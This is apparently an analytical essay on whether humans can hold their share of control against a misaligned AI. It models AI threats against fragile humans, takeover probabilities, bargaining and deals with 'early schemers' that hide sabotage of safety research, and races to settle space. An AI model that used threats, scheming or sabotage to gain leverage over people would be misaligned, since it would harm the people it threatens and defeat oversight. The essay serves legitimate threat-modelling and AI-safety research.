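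In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found only tentative evidence that the defence burden contributed to the Soviet Union's poor growth, and they thought its contribution was modest. They found that, after allowing for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of replacing labour with capital in the Soviet economy, which meant that each new round of investment added less output than the last. Japan and South Korea also accumulated capital quickly, but it continued to raise output there for longer.

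A modest effect on growth can still matter in a long rivalry. Suppose an economy half the size of its rival's grows one percentage point a year more slowly. After thirty years it is 37 percent of the rival's size. If the rival spends 6 percent of output on arms throughout, the smaller economy has to raise its own share from 12 percent to 16 percent to match that spending, and if the extra money comes out of investment, it falls behind faster. The rise in the estimated Soviet burden between the 1970s and the 1980s is consistent with this pattern, but it could also reflect a decision to build more weapons or a further increase in their cost.

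The Soviet Union was never an influence-only actor. Even with 20 percent of its output going to the military, it spent the rest on other things, including food, housing and factories. It is therefore better evidence about a poorer side that spends a larger share on arms than about an actor that wants only influence. Besides competing with the United States, it kept large forces on its border with China, and America's allies in Western Europe and Japan were rich, so its rivals' combined resources were much more than twice its own.

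## Threats against a side that has people to protect

In Hirshleifer's model, the worst a rival can do is take a side's income. Real rivals can also threaten people's lives, and a rival that doesn't care about people can do so without endangering anything it values. Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail includes two such problems.

A side with people to protect has two weaknesses. One is that human bodies are fragile. An AI indifferent to people could threaten them with a plague or damage the ecosystems they need, while its own machines kept running. The other is that people can change their minds. An AI that serves a person takes its goals from that person, so a rival that can't defeat the AI might instead persuade its owner to want something else. An AI with fixed goals and no owner doesn't have this second weakness.

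Capable AI systems on the humans' side wouldn't fully solve either problem. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. For example, a parent might hire a security guard to protect a child. Replacing the guard with a superhuman AI would improve the labour, but the child would be as easy to hurt as before. Carlsmith suggests that having to protect "frail biological humans" could be a "unique vulnerability" of good values.

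People's survival can also matter because they may be needed to decide how to use resources. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, points out that some values require living humans to work out what to spend resources on. If people die before they decide how to use their flexible influence, it is worth little to them.

### How much control protection costs

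In the one-percent example, humans put 9.9 units into influence against the AI's 1, which gave the AI about 9 percent of the control. Suppose humans now have to use half of their 9.9 units to protect people. That leaves 4.95 units to compete with, and the AI's share rises to 1/5.95, or about 17 percent. Here are the AI's shares for other levels of protection, as an illustration:

| Fraction of the 9.9 units spent on protecting people | AI's share of control |
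|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 50% |

Humans could instead take the 4.95 units from the 89.1 they spend on other goods. The AI would then stay at 9 percent, but humans would give up about one eighteenth of their other spending.

Making the threat may also use up some of the AI's resources. If the AI uses 0.1 units to create a threat and humans spend 4.95 units in response, its share is still about 15 percent. But if humans can answer the same threat with 0.5 units, its share falls slightly, to 8.7 percent. The AI gains from a threat only if humans spend more than 9.9 times as much on the response as it spent on the threat, because their budget for influence is 9.9 times as large as its own. Defences that take few resources could therefore make many threats not worth making.

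### What it would cost to keep people alive

*The Four Pillars*, a proposal for surviving engineered pandemics, gives prices for some of these defences. It starts from the fact that any pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and that air is the hardest route to block. The table shows how much each type of equipment reduces the particles a person inhales and what it costs over six months of use.

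| Equipment | Reduction in inhaled particles | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 mask | 10 to 100 times | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100 to over 1,000 times | $0.10–0.50 |
| Respirator with powered air supply | about 10,000 times | $5–15 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air | about 1 million times | $50–100 |

A $50 reusable respirator for each of the world's eight billion people would cost $400 billion, about a third of a percent of one year's world output. Hazmat suits for everyone, at $50 each per day, would cost $146 trillion a year, which is more than the world produces. Whether people can afford to protect themselves therefore depends on how much protection the threat requires.

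*The Four Pillars* cites studies suggesting that the United States could keep its infrastructure from collapsing by protecting between 12 and 45 million workers, who would run power stations, water systems and hospitals while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Some of this protection would also preserve influence, since a country has little ability to compete once its power stations have stopped.

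Workers still need somewhere safe to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only between people, workers can protect themselves by keeping their distance from each other. Distance would not be enough against *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. These bacteria might persist in soil and dust and infect plants and animals as well as people. Homes would then need filtered air and sterile surfaces, and people who survived indoors could still run out of food.

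Finland and Switzerland have built shelters for all their citizens that can withstand biological and chemical threats, but these would hold only about 0.2 percent of the world's population. Living in a sealed space also means giving up much of what makes life worth living. David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, lived for twelve years in a sterile room and a plastic bubble. *The Four Pillars* itself says that staying inside is not a viable long-term strategy.

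By the proposal's estimate, respirators, guidance on making buildings safe, and early detection could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire fighting* puts the total cost of Covid-19 in the United States alone at around $16 trillion, so the plan would be a bargain even at a thousand times its estimated cost.

In the 17 percent example, humans spend about 5 percent of their resources on protection. Five percent of world output would be twice what the world spends on its militaries each year. If the estimates in *The Four Pillars* are roughly right, defending against plagues alone should cost much less than that. But an AI can choose its threat after seeing which defences people have bought, so the total cost might be much higher than the cost of any one defence.

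### Protecting what people want

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested that matching a ruthless rival might in principle require people to stay in a "biobunker" to protect their bodies and to limit their exposure to outside ideas to protect their values.

Isolation harms people economically as well as personally. Suppose humans who cut themselves off lose a fifth of their resources because they trade less and learn less from each other. If they still spend a tenth of what remains on influence, the AI's share of control rises from 9 to 11 percent. They also lose a fifth of everything else they would have enjoyed, and many people would mind that much more than losing two percentage points of control.

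Filtering messages would be less drastic, but a filter has to distinguish manipulation from good arguments. In an online discussion with Christiano, one participant imagined changing their mind in a way that other people's AI systems hadn't predicted. The participant's own AI might then warn them that if they spoke about it, Christiano's AI would treat this as a sign that an attacker had compromised them and might block them. People would learn to keep unexpected thoughts to themselves, and moral progress would depend on what the filters let through.

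A delay before large decisions take effect might be a better compromise. If an owner had to wait a year before handing a company to an AI system, other people would have time to question the decision. Such a rule would do little against slow persuasion, though, and it would delay good decisions.

### Machines can be vulnerable too

An AI needs electricity, chips and buildings, and humans can threaten those. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use force to stop rivals from racing to build superintelligence. These powers might launch cyberattacks on data centres or physically strike the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs. An unaligned AI that depended on such sites would have to protect them too.

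If the AI in the 17 percent example had to spend half its unit guarding its machines, its share would fall back to 9 percent. Humans would also have an advantage in an exchange of threats because their budget is larger. They would gain whenever each unit they spent on threats forced the AI to spend more than about a tenth of a unit on defence.

The two sides don't face equal losses. An AI can keep copies of itself in several places and restart one after an attack, but a person's death is permanent. People also depend on much of the infrastructure that an AI uses, so cutting the power to a data centre may also cut it to a hospital. A side that cares about the patients will hesitate to do that.

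### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

How much the vulnerable side has to spend depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as the comparative investment each side needs to win. Recent evidence about AI's effect on this balance is mixed, and most of it concerns computer security.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave some large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited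 didn't change. This suggests that the extra discoveries gave attackers no new openings, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. The defenders had a head start, which they might not have against an AI as capable as their own.

Defenders also came out ahead by one measure in 23 contests between AI agents summarized in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). They patched 54 percent of vulnerabilities, while attackers gained initial access 28 percent of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter standard that required defenders to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests may be too few to reveal a moderate advantage for either side.

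Officials have been less optimistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. When Martin wrote in September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

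AI attackers also have weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. The figures come from Horizon3, a cybersecurity firm with a commercial interest in the subject. The weakness may be temporary, since developers can train models to recognise decoys.

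The outlook may be worse in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. *The Four Pillars* argues that detection, at least, should favour defenders in the long run, because recognising a dangerous pathogen should be easier than designing one. This seems plausible for a single sample, but defenders have to keep sampling all over the world, and an attacker needs only one pathogen to go unnoticed for long enough. If infections double every three days, a disease spreads from a thousandth of the population to nearly everyone in about a month.

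Threats may still work even if better defences make attacks rarer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that an aggressor could gain influence while the risk of an attack falls. Counting attacks would then miss the influence an aggressor gains when others give in to its threats.

### A button that nobody presses

Wei Dai devised a small game in which one side gives in before anyone does anything dangerous. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and both may lose. Their payoffs are:

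| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A wants to win but would much rather B win than both lose. B cares only about winning. The game has three steps.

1. A can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win.
2. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60 percent chance of winning.
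3. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

We can solve the game by starting with B's choice at step 2. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press.

A can foresee this at step 1. If A passes, B presses, and A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A presses, it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering gives A 2 for certain, so it surrenders. B wins outright and nobody presses the button, although A had the same button and the first chance to use it.

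A would have preferred an even contest, which is worth 2.5 to it, but can't have one because B would rather gamble with both sides' futures than accept even odds. If B also valued a win by the other side at 2, both would pass.

Small changes to the game lead to very different results, so a defence can be worth a great deal even if it stops only some attacks. If a defence lowered B's chance of winning with the button from 60 to 45 percent, pressing would be worth only 1.35 to B. B would then pass, so A would pass too and have an even chance of winning.

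The order of moves matters too. If B moves first, it presses at once, because it knows that if it passed, A would pass too. Pressing creates a 40 percent chance that both lose. The only reason nobody takes a risk in Dai's version is that A has time to surrender first.

Whether A surrenders also depends on what it expects to happen if B wins. If a win by B were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press the button itself. People who expected an AI to kill them all would have no reason to surrender to it. An AI that could convince them they would live comfortably under its control would be much more likely to get its way without a fight.

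### Whether the total is fixed

Dai used the game to argue that strategy-stealing can fail even for people who judge actions only by their results. Taylor's argument requires a unit-sum game, but the payoffs in this one can add up to 3, 5 or 0. Dai was puzzled that AI safety researchers give the strategy-stealing assumption so much weight, since payoffs in the world in general, and in technological races in particular, obviously don't have a fixed total.

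Greenblatt replied that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the situation is mostly unit-sum for *longtermists*, people who give most weight to the far future. They care mainly about long-run resources, whose total is nearly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything it reached.

Dai answered that large wars could destroy or degrade much of what the sides hope to divide. Even without a war, one side could threaten mutual destruction, and a more altruistic side couldn't copy that strategy. Dai also thought that a race to settle space could waste resources, while Greenblatt guessed that it would use up only a small fraction.

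Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy, given the values he thought the actors would have. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't make the outcome proportional. In the button game, the players avoid any waste, but the more cautious one still loses.

Greenblatt's view fits actors that care only about their own share of long-run resources. For them, a rival's victory is about as bad as destruction, so A's payoff of 2 becomes 0 and A presses the button as readily as B would. But most people care about more than their own share. If alignment were solved and the rivals were groups of humans with loyal AI systems, many on the losing side would much prefer the winners' future to no future. This would make them vulnerable to threats from any group that didn't much prefer their victory to destruction. Solving alignment would therefore remove misaligned AI as a dangerous rival, but some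 groups could still be more willing than others to risk destruction.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that smaller groups have less reason to help prevent a shared catastrophe. Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of human and machine extinction by one percentage point. A group that expects to control 9 percent of the future would gain 0.09 percent of it in expectation, while a group that expects to control the other 91 percent would gain about ten times as much. The larger group may therefore fund the measure alone and have less left to spend on influence, while the smaller group benefits without contributing.

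One way to avoid such threats is to stop actors that would make them from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of this constraint on competition, at least against actors that value growth and power for their own sake. He also finds this frightening, since a body strong enough to enforce the limits could become totalitarian, or end growth and discovery. A totalitarian enforcer could also threaten the people it was meant to protect.

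## Dividing the future by trade and bargaining

Rivals can agree to divide the future instead of fighting over it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that actors with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them wins everything. Besides avoiding the waste of a fight, trade can let each side give up what it values less for what it values more, for example when one side mostly wants near-term goods and the other mostly wants distant resources.

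Suppose a large group of locals cares mainly about life on Earth over the next century, and a small group of settlers cares mainly about what happens in other galaxies after that. There are 100 units of near-term goods, such as homes and medical care, and 100 units of rights to distant resources. The locals own 90 units of each and the settlers own 10. The locals value a near-term unit at 0.9 and a distant unit at 0.1, while the settlers value them the other way round. The settlers offer all 10 of their near-term units for distant ones. The result depends on the price (the numbers are illustrations):

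| Near-term units paid per distant unit | Distant units settlers end up with | Value to locals | Value to settlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 98 | 18 |
| 1/5 | 60 | 94 | 54 |
| 1/9 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The locals gain at any price above 1/9, and the settlers would pay up to 9. Long-run control moves to the settlers because they value it more. The settlers can gain control in a single exchange, whereas a saver who starts with a small share may need decades to catch up with a richer owner.

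If thousands of locals sell separately, the price tends towards the one in the bottom row. At a price of 1/5, the locals all want to sell, but the settlers only have enough to buy 50 of the locals' 90 units. Sellers then undercut each other until the price reaches 1/9. At that price, the settlers end up with every distant unit and the locals are no better off than before. The locals would do better to negotiate as a group.

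### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for what two negotiators would agree on. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the value each side gets from an agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the value each would get without one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats sides in identical positions the same way, it doesn't depend on the scale each side uses to measure value, and its answer stays the same if some rejected options become unavailable.

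If the locals negotiate as a group, the rule leaves the settlers with about 56 of the 100 distant units. In Christiano's example, an AI with a tenth of the resources would get a similar share, 53 percent, by outspending humans, but here the locals end up better off than they were at the start.

The rule also applies when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the locals and settlers have equal standing and have to divide one unit of distant resources that nobody owns yet. The settlers value each part of it equally, so a share $x$ is worth $x$ to them. The locals have diminishing returns, and the remaining $1-x$ is worth $\sqrt{1-x}$ to them. If both get nothing without an agreement, the rule maximises

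$$x\sqrt{1-x}$$

The maximum is at $x = 2/3$, so the settlers get two thirds.

If one percentage point of an equal split moves from the locals to the settlers, the settlers' value rises by 2 percent, from 0.50 to 0.51. The locals lose 2 percent of their share but only about 1 percent of their value, because their value is the square root of their share. The product of the two values therefore rises. Once the settlers have two thirds, another percentage point would add 1.5 percent to their value and take 1.5 percent from the locals', so the product stops rising.

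Diminishing returns also make the locals less willing to risk the talks breaking down. They would accept a guaranteed quarter of the resources in place of an even chance of getting everything, while the settlers would insist on half. One third of the resources still gives the locals 58 percent of the value they would get from having everything. If the locals' returns diminished faster, following a fourth root, the settlers would get 80 percent of the resources.

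The result changes if one side can keep something without an agreement:

| Settlers' fallback | Locals' fallback | Settlers' agreed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 25% | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 25% | 41% |
| 25% | 25% | 52% |

A guaranteed quarter raises the settlers' share by 8 points but the locals' share by 26. The locals value the first quarter half as much as the whole, so with it guaranteed they no longer have much to fear if talks break down. People with modest aims might therefore do better to secure a minimum first and bargain over the rest later. This also means sides may arm, or threaten destruction as in the button game, just to strengthen their position in peaceful talks.

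### What trade can and can't satisfy

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether trade could give most value systems most of what they want. In its main example, most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each group gets nearly the best future it can imagine.

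Ord, in *Moral Trade*, calls an exchange a moral trade when both parties come away thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Disagreement can make such trades easier. In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) argues that even pro-life and pro-choice advocates could exchange commitments that both sides welcome.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe goods that serve two value systems at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise, which each group might much prefer to getting half of the resources. But two groups that care about worship and disagree about which god to worship have little to offer each other. Either might gain more by trading with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

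Trade helps least when both sides care about the distant future as much as the present and value each extra galaxy as much as the last. If each side also has a very particular idea of how to use a galaxy, neither can do much better than keep what it has. People who want a good life on Earth would therefore gain a lot from trading with an influence-only actor, while another influence-only actor would gain little.

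Altruists will not be the only ones who want galaxies. A rich person might want more shrines to their own image, or more galaxies than a rival has. Forethought guesses that if 1% of people are altruistic, they might make up about 10% of those who value resources this way. If so, trade could raise altruists' share of the distant future about tenfold but still leave most of it to people with other aims. The guess is very rough, and the essay gives reasons why more people might want galaxies as they grow richer.

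The terms of a bargain also depend on when it is made. People who want a few things badly and everything else only mildly might accept a modest share if they bargained today. Once they had those few things, they would value each additional unit of resources equally and would be harder to satisfy. In Nash's terms, they would change from locals into settlers. A group that wants distant resources therefore has a reason to bargain early, even though its trading partners may do better by waiting.

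Even trades that everyone wants may not happen. If only a few people hold power, many value systems will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which from a hedonist's perspective arguably prohibit the best goods money can buy. Threats are another problem, since one side may use them to extract resources without offering anything in return.

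MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make contracts "iron-clad", but this may be harder over long distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a hypothetical deal in which Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote some resources to producing pleasure if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. From space, a computer running copies of Earl may look much like a computer doing something else, so Earl can't easily tell whether Andy has kept his word.

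MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent, which still leaves most of the possible value unrealized.

### Deals between humans and AI systems

Some researchers have proposed similar bargains with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* starts from a case in which humans and AIs have nothing to trade. If each side acts as one bloc and values every additional unit of resources as much as the last, whatever one side gains the other loses. A deal becomes more promising if the AI systems have different goals from one another, or if they value each additional unit less than the last.

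Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect a more capable one, probably with different goals, to replace it. Since that successor doesn't exist yet, the system can negotiate only with humans.

The AI would offer to demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it knows about. In return, humans would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, such as a cause it favoured or computing time to think about what it wants.

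#### What it would take to buy cooperation

An AI that values all resources equally may want a very large share of them in return for cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes one with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. Humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to make cooperation worthwhile. Even a sincere offer that large might not work. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives an example in which humans promise half of future resources and have a 50 percent chance of following through, but the AI halves that probability because it can't fully trust the evidence. The promise is then worth only 12.5 percent of future resources to the AI, which is enough to prevent a rebellion with a 10 percent chance of success but not one with a 15 percent chance.

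Forethought suggests training AI systems to have sharply diminishing returns, so that wealth of $w$ dollars is worth

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

No amount of wealth is worth more than 1 to this AI, so a 50 percent chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks humans are 51 percent likely to pay, humans need to offer only about $394, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year. If the AI is 10,000 times less averse to risk, they need to offer about $3.94 million, which could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system.

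The proposal turns the AI into an extreme version of the locals, who settled for less because they didn't want to gamble. But it fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. If the AI sees a 50 percent chance of takeover and a 49 percent chance of payment, no sum is large enough to dissuade it. Small payments are therefore most useful with AI systems that are still weak enough to doubt they would win. Developers also have to train this attitude to risk successfully, even though they have failed to give the AI the goals they intended. Forethought thinks this is easier than training the intended goals because many different levels of risk aversion would work.

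#### Whether either side can trust the other

Humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, so the AI can't easily tell a real offer from a test. Even if it believes the offer, it can't own property or enforce a contract in court. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the people making the offer may have no authority over what they promise. For example, an AI company can make a payment this month but can't commit future governments to hand over a galaxy.

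To get around this, the taxonomy favors deals that both sides can complete soon, with payments the AI can verify and nobody can take back. For example, an AI could reveal hidden sabotage in exchange for computing time it uses immediately. Such deals seem sensible for buying evidence, but they are less useful to an AI that wants resources in the distant future. Humans also have to trust the AI. They can check a reported security flaw right away, but they can't verify in advance a promise never to attempt a takeover.

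Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one small deal that researchers have tried. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal over 75 percent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than a chance to raise the objection with Fish directly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that payment can buy an AI's cooperation, though the donation does start a record of humans keeping their word.

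Transformer also reports a proposal for honesty policies, under which developers would mark genuine offers with a credible tag and compensate AI systems they had deceived for safety tests. The more situations such a policy covers, the fewer tests developers can run in secret. A standing reward for confessions might lead an AI to scheme so that it has something to confess.

The benefits may be modest even if a deal works. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* roughly estimates that promising 10 percent of a company's equity for payments to AIs might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that is worth the money depends on how bad a takeover would be, but it would not replace other precautions.

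### Selling the long run too cheaply

A trade that both sides want today can still be a mistake. Suppose the locals sell all their distant units at the competitive price of 1/9, then think carefully and decide that near-term and distant units are equally valuable, at 0.5 each. By their new values, their holdings were worth 90 before the sale and are worth 50 now. The settlers want at least 9 near-term units for each distant one, so even if the locals offered everything they had, they could buy back only 11 of the 90 units they sold. If they have already consumed their near-term goods, they can't buy back any.

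The sellers' children could be in an even worse position, having never agreed to the sale or enjoyed what it paid for.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raises this worry about *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims on space resources and can trade them for assets on Earth, so the wealthy end up with most of the galaxies. The critique compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the economy.

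According to the critique, the sellers would lose more than luxuries. If the resources a person controls determine how long they can live, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. People who thought they had diminishing returns might then find that they value each extra galaxy almost as much as the last. But some people might never want more than an ordinary human life, and they would not be making a mistake by selling their galaxies for little.

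Several safeguards could limit the damage:

- **A waiting period.** According to the critique, a supplement to *AI 2040* suggests making people wait before they can sell. This helps only if people use the time to reflect.
- **Gradual release.** The supplement also considers distributing 10 percent of space resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. If the locals could sell only a tenth of their distant units before changing their minds, they would lose 4 units of value instead of 40.
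- **Unsellable shares.** The critique would ban sales altogether, along with long leases and loans secured on the shares. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and American law stops people from signing away most pension rights.
- **Temporary agreements.** Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

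A ban on sales protects people who would regret selling, but it also denies gains to everyone who wouldn't. In the example, both sides would return to the outcomes in the top row of the first table, and the settlers would lose most of what trade could have given them. Gradual release seems a better compromise, since it permits some trade while leaving most of the resources for people who know more about what they want.

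A commenter on the critique pointed out that people could claim more shares in later rounds by copying themselves or raising offspring loyal to their values. The author suggested counting all copies as one person, but that wouldn't address loyal offspring. Whoever is strongest when a round is due might also cancel it or change its rules.

*On owning galaxies* raises the same doubt as Mowshowitz about whether property rights will survive the arrival of advanced AI. If they don't, someone who sold a claim on a galaxy for a house on Earth may be better off than the buyer for as long as they can keep the house.

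## A race to settle space

If nobody respects claims on distant galaxies, each galaxy may go to whoever gets there first. The economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers in this situation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) and concluded that those who put everything into spreading would come to dominate the frontier, even if few people wanted that at the start.

In the model, a *seed* is a probe that can build a colony. After a seed lands at a star, its colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Settlers choose which stars to aim for, how long to grow before launching, how many seeds to send, and how fast and tough to make them. The first seed to reach a star keeps it, so a nation's claim on space resources has no effect unless its seed arrives first. Hanson ignored differences in how hard stars are to defend.

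The number of new colonies a colony can expect to found, if every star within range is free, is

$$G = \frac{R}{C A}$$

Here $R$ is the amount of resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, $C$ is the amount needed to build and launch each seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. $R$ rises the longer the colony grows before launching, $C$ rises with the speed of the seeds, and $A$ rises with the length of the trip.

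If frontier settlers regularly start more than one new colony each, some can start fewer and move faster instead, by launching sooner or building faster seeds. Their descendants then pull ahead. This continues until frontier settlers are moving as fast as they can without dying out. At that point $G$ is 1, so on average only one of a frontier colony's seeds survives to start a new colony, even if the colony launches an enormous number.

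Suppose seeds fly 100 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years. Patient settlers grow for 100 years before launching and found ten colonies each. Hasty settlers launch after 50 years and found one colony each. After 30,000 years, the patient settlers have spread 10,000 light-years and the hasty ones 12,000, so the hasty ones reach each new region first.

Nobody has to plan this outcome. Hanson assumed only that settlers' values vary or change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest to get ahead.

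### What the settlers leave behind

Hanson compared the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier settlers use whatever supports rapid growth. They have little interest in projects that take a long time to yield benefits, which might include collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass. If settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they will use what they can to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

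The trunks could be worth a lot to someone more patient. Hanson noted that slower waves of settlers might follow and live on what the first wave had ignored. But a wave that starts from the same place and travels at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed reaches less than half the volume. He thought neglecting slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. The model also assumes that technology doesn't change, and it leaves out agreements between colonies.

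Wei Dai asked at the time whether the pressure to burn resources would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied by email that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

### Burning half a galaxy to win half of another

Dai later proposed a much simpler model. Two sides each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each burns some of its half as fuel, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they burn. If side A burns $c_A$ and side B burns $c_B$, A ends up with

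$$(0.5 - c_A) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

When both sides burn 0.25 of a galaxy, neither can do better by burning more or less. If A burned another 0.01, for example, it would gain slightly less than 0.01 of the new galaxy. The sides split the new galaxy evenly, as they could have done without burning anything, and together they have burned a quarter of the two galaxies. Only the new galaxy is at stake here, whereas in the earlier contests over arms the sides fought over existing output.

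Now suppose A cares only about expansion and burns its whole half. (This extension and the variations below are illustrations, not Dai's.) B's best reply is to burn about 0.21:

| | A burns | B burns | A ends with | B ends with | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree not to race | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both want as much as they can get | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A wants only expansion | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.29 |

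A takes 71 percent of the new galaxy but only 55 percent of everything that survives, because B still has most of its old half. A also ends up with slightly less than if it had raced for ordinary reasons.

In this model, A ends up with at most 55 percent by burning everything, whatever the size of the prize. If the prize is small, it adds little to what A owns. If the prize is two galaxies or more, it is also worthwhile for B to burn its whole half, and the two sides end up equal. An expansion-only actor therefore has little advantage over an equally rich ordinary rival that sees how much is at stake.

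The waste depends on how often the sides have to race. If a single race decides who gets a hundred new galaxies, both sides burn everything they have, but that is only about 1 percent of the total. If they race for one galaxy at a time, they burn half a galaxy for each one they win.

### Agreeing not to race

Two ordinary rivals in Dai's model would both gain by agreeing not to race. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished such races, which everyone would like to stop, from competition with an actor that doesn't want to stop. His main example was an actor with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people and someone who wanted to fill it with paperclips could agree that this was absurd, but the locust-like actor would not, because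 burning the galaxy is what it wants.

Whether B can make a deal with A depends on what A wants. Suppose A is an influence-only actor that cares about its share of everything that survives. Racing would get it 55 percent. If B offers it 60 percent of both galaxies intact, A gets a larger share and B keeps 0.8 of a galaxy instead of 0.59. If A instead cares only about its share of the new galaxy, B can offer it 75 percent, more than the 71 percent it would win by racing. A might also give B its half of the old galaxy, which it would no longer need as fuel. B has nothing to offer only if A values racing or burning fuel for its own sake.

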